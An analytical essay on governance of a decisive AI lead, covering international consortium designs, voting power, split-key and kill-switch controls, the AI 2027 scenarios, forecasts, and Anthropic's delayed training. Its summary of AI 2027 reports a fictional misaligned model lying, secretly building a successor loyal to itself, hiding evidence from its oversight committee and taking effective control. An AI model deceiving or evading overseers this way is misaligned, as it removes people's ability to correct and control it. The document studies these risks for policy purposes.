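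*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium open to every state. A treaty would make it the only organization allowed to train advanced AI. It would keep its models at one very secure site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. That limit was strict even in 2023, since by Belfield's figures GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, had used about 20 times as much.

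MAGIC's members would share scientific results, such as new medicines, and later the economic gains from more general systems, but they would not necessarily see its internal research. *Multinational AGI Consortium* gives no voting rule, a serious gap because somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to release. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight", which could mean, for example, one vote per country or one per person. The host would have custody of everything. A host such as Singapore, a small country on good terms with both the United States and China, might not dare to keep the lead for itself, but it might be unable to stop a larger country from taking it.

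People use the slogan "CERN for AI" for several different plans. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 because accelerators had become too expensive for any one European country. Each member state has one vote in its council, whatever it pays, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI project that copied these rules would have mostly European members with equal votes, and it would let their scientists use its computers and anyone download its weights. It could do useful science but could not keep a lead. Belfield therefore thinks the analogy fails for the most advanced AI, which has far more military importance than particle physics. A CERN for AI that kept its weights secret would need different rules on openness and a rule for who holds the weights, which CERN never needed.

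### What the voting rules would do

Unanimity protects every member from being outvoted but makes decisions hard to reach. If each member approves a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* members approve is 0.9ⁿ. Five members would all approve 59 percent of the time, and ten members 35 percent. Governments consult each other and trade favors, so close allies would probably agree more often than this.

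The default when members disagree also matters. If ten governments must all consent before a training run continues, one nervous government can stop it. If stopping the run requires unanimous consent instead, and each government independently has a 90 percent chance of wanting to stop, the run would still continue about 65 percent of the time. In a fast takeoff, there might be no time for a second vote.

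Weighted voting makes decisions easier to reach than unanimity does. Suppose five members hold 52, 15, 13, 12 and 8 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs 67 percent to pass. The largest member has a veto, because the other four together have only 48 percent. To pass a proposal, it needs either the second-largest member, which brings the total to exactly 67 percent, or any two of the other three. If each member independently approves with probability 0.9, proposals pass about 90 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if all five must agree.

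A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts, for each member, the combinations that would fail if that member left. Here, the largest member is decisive in all 12 winning combinations, the second-largest in 4, and each of the others in 2. The largest member therefore has 12 of the 22 decisive positions, or about 55 percent.

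| Share of votes | Power if 51 votes are needed | Power if 67 are needed | Power if 68 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| 15% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| 13% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| 12% | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| 8% | 0% | 9% | 13% |

With 67 votes needed, the member with 13 percent has no more power than the one with 8, so it would be paying for five percentage points that give it no extra influence. Raising the threshold to 68 would give all four smaller members equal power, while lowering it to 51 would leave them with none. The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic among allies with a history of voting together. If the four smaller members always voted as a bloc, the bloc and the largest member would need each other's votes and so have equal power.

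In Forethought's proposed project, a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that letting the United States run the project from day to day makes it more feasible and less bureaucratic. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

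The main constraint on major decisions would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Any four could block a decision, even four small ones with only a few percent of the votes between them. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves this requirement out and asks only for two thirds of the votes, which might barely restrain the United States. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent on offer and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

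### How Intelsat's members reduced American control

The United States dominated Intelsat when it began in 1964, because only American companies and rockets could do most of the work. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had created, managed the system and held 61 percent of the votes. Western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent. The most important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the American share, or 73.5 percent at the start. The United States therefore had a veto, but so did the Europeans if they voted together, since everyone else had only 69.5 percent.

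European governments resented this arrangement, partly because American firms won most of the contracts. But they had agreed to it only as a temporary measure, and the members negotiated a permanent one between 1969 and 1971. Under the new rules, which took effect in 1973, each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the satellites, and no share could exceed 40 percent. On important questions, the other governors could outvote the United States if nearly all of them agreed. An international staff replaced Comsat as manager by the end of the decade.

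The United States still controlled the rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, it agreed to launch them only if the two countries used the satellites for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat. They accepted, but the episode helped persuade European countries to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges differences between satellites and AI but argues that the model still applies. The biggest difficulty is the gap between the temporary and permanent agreements. Intelsat's members took nine years to reach the second agreement, and could wait because a communications satellite gave nobody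 the power to dominate them. A country with a decisive lead in AI would have little reason to negotiate a second agreement.

### The Multilateral Force and the American veto

NATO's members tried to share nuclear weapons in the early 1960s and failed. The American plan for a Multilateral Force would have put 200 Polaris missiles on 25 ships. Several countries would have owned the ships jointly and supplied mixed crews. American officials hoped this would give West Germany a part in nuclear defense without a bomb of its own.

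The allies could not settle who would decide to fire. The United States insisted on a veto, and American law barred it from giving up custody of the warheads. Critics asked why Europeans should pay for missiles they could launch only with American permission, when the United States already had plenty. Some American officials hinted that Washington might give up its veto if Europe united politically, but this alarmed people, especially in Moscow, who did not want German officers involved in a launch decision.

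A destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for more than a year and showed that such crews could work in practice. President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless stopped pressing the allies to join in December 1964. Two years later NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy but cannot order or veto an American launch. Belfield expects a similar arrangement for AI. The group has lasted 60 years, which suggests that allies will accept consultation without votes if they believe the leader would defend them, and if their only alternative is to build the weapon themselves.

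### Keys that several states hold

A technical veto stops a member from acting without permission, whatever its government decides. Britain and the United States used a simple one for the 60 Thor missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. A British officer had one key and an American officer another, and a nuclear launch required both keys.

Cryptography can do something similar for model weights. The project encrypts them, then divides the decryption key so that, for example, any six of nine members can rebuild it but five learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. In the simplest version, which needs two members out of three, the project treats the key as a number, picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each member one point on the line. One member alone can't work out the key,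 because countless lines pass through a single point, but any two members can combine their points to find the line and where it crosses the axis. To require six members, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

If Forethought's project split one decryption key equally among its founders, the United States could veto board decisions but could not stop six other founders from decrypting the weights. It would surely object. The project could instead require two keys, one held by the United States and one split so that any five of the other eight founders could reconstruct it.

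Split keys protect a stored model much better than a running one. Chips cannot yet run a large model at a practical speed while its weights stay encrypted, so the members have to unlock the weights before anyone can use them. A host with physical access could then try to copy them. Chips with protected areas would make copying harder, but a state with enough time might break in, as it might at the Abu Dhabi site.

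Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he likens to "distributing a veto". He also describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving signed permits. These would be safer than an ordinary kill switch. A host can block an order to stop by cutting a cable, but cutting the cable would also block the permits, so the chips would slow down or stop. Under either design, the host could still move copied weights to chips without these locks, and the United States has more of those than anyone.

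Any technical veto can also cause trouble among members who are all acting in good faith. Forethought wants the leaders of all nine founding countries to have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. If any one of them could use the switches alone, the project would need unanimous consent to keep running, whatever its voting rules. If each founder were independently willing to continue 90 percent of the time, all nine would be willing only 39 percent of the time. A hacker could also shut the project down by breaching any one of the nine governments. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce both problems, but it would give a defecting host more time to disconnect the switches.

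### If the host leaves with the lead

The main objection to any coalition is that the member with custody can use the others' money and researchers to get ahead, then take over the data centers and keep the result. The atomic partnership ended much this way. An AI coalition could make the temptation stronger, because its members would pool resources to build something much bigger than any would have built alone. Forethought suggests training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the United States seized only the half of the compute on its own soil, it could still do runs 1.5 to 5 times larger than if the project had never existed.

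One reply is that the host would gain little by leaving, which is the reason for giving the United States 52 percent. Suppose the lead is worth 100 to whoever has it, and the United States gets 52 by staying, 100 by leaving successfully and nothing if it tries and fails. It should leave only if its chance of success is above 52 percent. If all nine founders had equal shares, it would get 11 by staying, and an 11 percent chance would be enough. But the United States would probably not lose everything if it failed, because it would still have its own companies and army. If it kept 30 after failing, it should leave at any chance above 31 percent.

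The calculation also treats the lead as if it were money. A president who thought that an ally was about to block a vital military use of AI might leave the coalition even if staying were more profitable. The United States could lose votes only on major decisions, which are the ones most worth leaving over.

Allies could also threaten to retaliate, and Forethought lists withholding chips and chipmaking machines, supplying China instead, and building a rival project as ways to do so. Belfield thinks a joint project without the United States could be credible enough to give allies some leverage, but doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would defy the country that protects them from China. These threats would work best before the coalition forms, when allies can still use them to negotiate better terms. Afterwards the host would already have its chips, and in a fast takeoff an embargo would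 hurt the host only after its lead had become decisive.

The coalition could try to train the AI to resist a takeover of the project by the host country. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the rules for training the AI should prevent loyalty to any single country or person, and a model that kept to those rules might refuse to help with a takeover. The host could try to retrain the model, but some of the staff it needed might be foreigners who had gone home.

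No single one of these measures would stop a determined host for long, but together they could make a seizure take weeks instead of an afternoon, and it might fail. Whether that delay is enough depends on the other members' resources. If half of the compute is on their territory and they can rebuild the key, they could continue the project without the host and perhaps keep up with it. They could protest but not continue the project if all the machines were in the United States, as Belfield proposes.

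Bostrom would avoid much of this by encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares in the companies that build AGI, under rules set by the host government. He thinks this is more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because investors can buy shares without waiting for a treaty. Foreign shareholders would have some votes and a claim on the profits from a lead. But they would hold no keys, so if the host government seized the company, they would get only what it chose to pay them.

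## Who controls the leading project in AI 2027 and other scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published forecast of who would control a decisive AI lead. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose leaders control the lead at first and later share control with the government through a committee. The story has two endings, one in which the committee keeps control and another in which the AI pursues its own goals.

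Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He and his coauthors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write AI 2027.

### OpenBrain and the White House

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centers at the end of 2025, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. It uses its models mainly to speed up its own AI research. The government is only a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying more help from the company with cyber operations, data analysis and research.

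In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its newest model, Agent-2. Outside the company, only a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do. OpenBrain briefs the government in February, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. A staffer writes the president a memo with options up to full nationalization, but his advisers from the tech industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. After China steals Agent-2's weights, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, but the company still directs the model.

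By May the contract requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees who might leak safety concerns. In August officials wiretap the staff and draw up a plan to give rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger.

In AI 2027, the government gains partial control of the leading project only in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a much stronger model, Agent-4. According to the memo, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. The White House also worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful, so it amends the government's contract with the company, without a new law from Congress, to create an Oversight Committee on which officials and company leaders manage the project together.

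The president considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. This is one of the story's less convincing steps. In June, removing all the company's researchers would have slowed its research by half, so they still had leverage. By autumn the staff can barely follow what the AI is doing, and it is hard to see why their protests would stop a frightened president.

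China centralizes earlier and for a different reason: it has too few chips to spread among competing companies. In mid-2026 its leader starts to nationalize AI research. The best researchers begin merging into a group led by the company DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI compute, but that is only 10 percent of the world's total, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent.

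### Two endings with the same committee

Both endings of AI 2027 start with a committee vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to stop and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other.

In *AI 2027*, after the vote to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 keeps the committee from seeing alarming evidence and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. By 2028, people still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, so the company and the state keep their legal powers but have no real control. In 2030, an AI that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart designed together kills nearly everyone.

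After the vote to slow down, outside researchers help prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. This narrows the company's lead over DeepCent. To protect the remaining lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five next-best American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. According to a footnote, nobody stops him because the rival chief executives agree not to sue and accept token payments in return for joining OpenBrain's new leadership. If one of them refused, the president would need a legal power that he may not have.

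The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Each can read the others' conversations with the AI, so no member can use it to plot against the rest without their seeing it. The committee gives both parties equal access to the AI during the 2028 election, and the vice president wins. Nobody elected the committee, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors find it plausible that it would keep its power permanently, but also plausible that it would hand control to Congress.

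### A government project

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had predicted a much larger role for the state. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, according to a chapter summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and keep their owners, but they would work under the government's direction, roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and democratic allies would form a coalition.

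He thinks national security would force this, because superintelligence would decide wars, no startup could protect it from Chinese spies, and no government would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese theft leads only to guards and stricter rules. Officials join the company's management only because of fear of OpenBrain and its AI.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, also starts from security. It examines what a government-backed project would need, without assuming that starting one would be wise. The Harrises interviewed data center engineers, former special forces members and intelligence officers, among others, and concluded that today's AI companies could not keep their model weights from China or protect their buildings from sabotage. One attack they describe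 would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. If they are right, the companies will need the state's protection, and the state can set conditions for it. But a government can guard a building without directing the work inside, so the need for protection is a better reason to expect shared custody than state command.

### Scenarios from 2026

By early 2026 several American companies were competing for the lead, and none dominated as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore retells the story with two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind OpenBrain. These competitors would help a president in a dispute with OpenBrain, because he could turn to one of them, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. But a committee that controlled only OpenBrain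 would have no control over two nearly equal projects.

A coalition ends up in control in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on joint regulation, with the two governments controlling new chips together and auditing each other's data centers. Private companies would still build the models. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes several companies in several countries improving their systems slowly, so that none gains a decisive lead.

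Two mechanisms are supposed to make the deal work. The first is that most progress would come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop an idea from spreading. The second is a threat that 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each government could destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own. Each would have a veto over every leading project but couldn't direct the other's.

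*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has almost no procedure for deciding which uses of compute the governments would allow. This is a serious gap, because two governments that disagreed about a training run would have no rule for deciding whether it continues. The only remedy Plan A describes in detail is the threat to destroy the chips, which is far too drastic for a dispute over one run.

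### What a detailed story can show

Adding details to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. The slowdown ending in AI 2027 requires at least six things to happen: one company gets well ahead, someone leaks its secret, the White House gets a share of management, the committee votes to stop, rival executives give up their compute, and the safer model works. If each had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent.

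People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Others estimated the chance that this would happen after a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although every future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

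An outcome can be likely even when each story that leads to it is unlikely. If five mutually exclusive stories each had a 12 percent chance and all ended with the state in command, the state would have a 60 percent chance of ending up in command. Doubting the 6–4 vote is therefore no reason to dismiss the possibility of joint management.

Writing out the steps of a scenario also exposes the weak ones. Kokotajlo's group calls this method "scenario scrutiny", and the host Kevin Frazier discussed it on a Lawfare podcast as a test of policy proposals. The footnote about rival chief executives is a good example. In a full story, the writer has to explain why the executives let the president merge their companies, which a short summary could leave out, although the story can't show that real executives would agree.

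A widely read forecast can also affect the events it predicts. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, and an official who has read about a late and panicky government response might try to respond sooner.

### The forecasts and the events of 2025 and 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable technological progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in. Several forms of state control, however, arrived well before AI 2027 had predicted.

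| Form of control | Date in *AI 2027* | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More defense contracts for AI companies | Late 2026 | Early: large agreements from July 2025, classified work by spring 2026 |
| Officials examine unreleased models | February 2027 | Early but voluntary: testing from 2024, a formal scheme in August 2026 |
| Britain's testers lose sight of the best models | May 2027 | Early: the June 2026 cutoff, then reports in September of lost access |
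| Plans to use the Defense Production Act on AI companies | August 2027 | Early: a threat in February 2026, over terms of use instead of compute |
| State allocation of China's compute | Mid-2026 | Late: in the five-year plan, but companies still use their own chips |
| Merger of China's leading AI projects | From mid-2026 | Has not happened |
| Clearances for everyone working on the best models | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
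| Joint management by company and state | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| Merger of American companies' compute | November 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecast about China has been the least accurate. AI 2027 assumed that a shortage of chips would force Chinese AI companies to join together, but so far the party-state has apparently preferred to keep several of them competing. Beijing has steered the companies and restricted their staff's travel, though DeepSeek's founder still runs a private company and raises money from investors.

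Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have also done badly. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked his forecasts as of May 21, 2026, and found that most of the technical ones were right or on course. But there had been no voluntary merger and no coordinated coalition of democracies, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to build a project. Export controls had loosened, though the November rule on Chinese customers has since partly tightened them. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these results are interim.

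The measures that came early mostly gave the state information or a veto. Shared management or a merger would let it direct the work, but neither exists yet. *AI 2027* also includes nothing like the US government's two strongest actions of 2026, the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and the export order that took Anthropic's best models offline. In the scenario, OpenBrain accepts each new control because it wants the president's goodwill, whereas Anthropic went to court.

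### The November 2026 update and the time left

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which the fictional OpenBrain reaches five months later. The slow grade for 2025 is consistent with this because it covered benchmark scores, revenue and other measures, most of which do not show how much AI is speeding up research.

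All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire every human researcher than have the world's best researchers and no AI. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

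The direction of the change is more certain than the exact dates. Extending recent trends in several simple ways gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027, but only after the forecasters discard every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance. A model that fit the evidence this poorly may be wrong in other ways, and Lifland and his coauthors could not settle on what had gone wrong. METR's estimate was also very uncertain.

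Their forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that in early 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028. By the end of that year, his date for fully automated coding had reached late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028.

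Other forecasters have shortened their estimates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers many skeptics, but also Paul Christiano, who doubted in 2014 that a small project could overpower the world and now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

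If the group is right about 2027, institutions have at most about 390 days from early December, and perhaps far fewer. The Pentagon case took 206 days from Hegseth's determination to an appeals ruling, so two such cases in a row would take longer than that. Bills now before Congress expire on January 3, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Intelsat's members needed nine years to replace their temporary agreement with a permanent one. But the White House took only about two months in 2026 to turn an executive order into a testing scheme.

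On this timetable, a state that wanted more control over a lead would probably have to rely on existing powers and contracts. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* needs only an amended contract. If OpenBrain agreed, the two sides could sign it in a day, but an unwilling company could dispute it for months.

Lifland and his coauthors want an industry-wide pause instead, followed by an international agreement like Plan A. They warn that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The lead could then be gone before the committee, the company and the president had settled who controlled it, which could take months.

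## How a company, a state and a coalition would each use a lead

The holder of a decisive lead would have to decide how to use its current system and how fast to build the next one. A company would want to earn money from its AI and stay ahead of competitors, and it would answer to its directors, investors and host government. A state would want to be safe from other states. It would answer to courts and, in a democracy, to voters, though officials could keep much of their use of the AI secret. A coalition would also want security, but it would have to avoid uses that drove its members to leave. Each member government would answer only to its own country, leaving no one accountable to the coalition's population as a whole.

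### When a holder would slow down

Suppose the holder could delay its next system and use the time to make it safer. In a simple model, it delays if:

risk reduction × loss × holder's share of the loss > cost of delay

The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of its economic output. The delay is then worth $1 trillion to the world, but a company that would bear 1 percent of the loss counts only $10 billion of that. If the delay costs $50 billion, the company goes ahead, while a state or coalition that would bear more than 5 percent of the loss waits. If the state also fears that a rival will overtake it, and counts this as another $400 billion, it goes ahead too unless it would bear more than 45 percent of the loss.

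| Holder | Share of the loss | Value of the delay | If delay costs $50 billion | If it costs $450 billion | Risk reduction that would justify $450 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% | $10 billion | Presses on | Presses on | 45 points |
| State | 25% | $250 billion | Delays | Presses on | 1.8 points |
| Coalition | 60% | $600 billion | Delays | Delays | 0.75 points |

The company's share could not be much higher than 1 percent, because 1 percent of $100 trillion is $1 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic's $965 billion valuation earlier in 2026, and a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should remain liable for the harm they do, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

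The people who run a company could lose more than their shares, because a catastrophe might kill them and their families. A chief executive who took this seriously might delay even when delay was bad for investors. A president might count less than the country's full share of the loss, because it could come after the next election.

In the model, every holder also loses the same amount by waiting. But a company two years ahead of its nearest rival would lose few customers by delaying, because they would have no better alternative. It might therefore be more careful than today's companies, which compete closely, but only if it knew how far ahead it was. It might not know this, because rivals do not always reveal their best systems.

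### Anthropic's restricted model and delayed training

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By early June it had expanded access to 150 organizations in 15 countries, and Fable, the public version, followed on June 9. The company kept growing during the two months it held the model back. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter, more than in all of 2025.

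The restriction may also have weakened Anthropic's claim to make such decisions alone. The Cairo Review argues that a company concedes the main premise behind state control when it calls its own model too dangerous for general release.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work that includes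 alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

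Anthropic's other measure, which may do more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a similar delay of 37 days to superintelligence, but it uses a model built by Lifland's group, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimate.

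Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and 14 days roughly indicates how much competition matters to him, because a law would slow his rivals too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also describes the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training by September, when Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers left.

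Even the 60-day wait might be too short. Gould and Bostock calculate that it would gain about four months. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began his campaign in September, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

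Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it only sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost. The November delay doesn't show who is right, because it may have cost Anthropic very little. Its existing models stayed on sale, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors thought Amodei had sacrificed much.

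### How the NSA used Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, was reportedly among the first 40 organizations to get Mythos. According to Curry, the agency began with its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the offensive use as already under way. Both rely on the same Financial Times report, so it is unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in a live attack.

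A state has a reason to use such a model differently from the company that made it. The NSA can tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows so that Microsoft can protect everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The agency reportedly kept one Windows flaw secret for more than five years, until someone stole its tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 other attackers used that tool to spread the WannaCry worm, which locked computers in about 150 countries and made British hospitals cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The United States had received the intelligence, but much of the damage happened in other countries. The same problem arises in the delay model whenever a state bears only a quarter of the loss.

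Disagreement among officials limits what a state can do with a lead. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But by August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

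### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people wanted it to use this advantage to stop other countries from getting them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in early 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

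In June 1946 President Truman's government proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. No country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. In July he refused to give the military custody of the bombs, telling officials that a weapon that killed so many women and children was not an ordinary military weapon.

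The United States had less power than its atomic monopoly suggests, which may partly explain its apparent restraint. It had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, none of them assembled. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response to an American attack. The American lead was therefore probably not decisive, and a president with a decisive AI lead would have fewer practical reasons to hold back. Truman's moral objection might still apply, but only if that president shared it.

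The United States also did not slow down while it was ahead. It had 50 atomic bombs by mid-1948 and about 170 a year later. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that had planned a long delay around that estimate would have had nearly four years less than it expected.

### How sharing would change a coalition's choices

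A coalition would find it easier to use a lead for defense than for attack, because a secret weapon would be much harder to share widely than a defensive tool. If nine governments knew about a flaw in Windows, each would want to protect its own hospitals and banks, and any one of them could tell Microsoft. Anthropic could share Mythos with organizations in 15 countries because most of them were looking for flaws in their own systems.

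Members can also slow a military campaign, as they did during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. The alliance's 19 members had overwhelming air power, but governments could object to particular targets, and France kept some bridges in Belgrade off the list. American commanders complained that this slowed the campaign, which lasted 78 days. The United States kept its stealth aircraft under separate orders, so the allies had less say over the most advanced weapons. Two years later, it began the war in Afghanistan largely outside NATO's command, even though the allies had offered to help.

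NATO allies' objections spared some targets in the Kosovo war, but they also gave the United States a reason to act alone next time. In an AI coalition, the United States might likewise keep a separate model for military use, leaving its partners with control over only the less important one.

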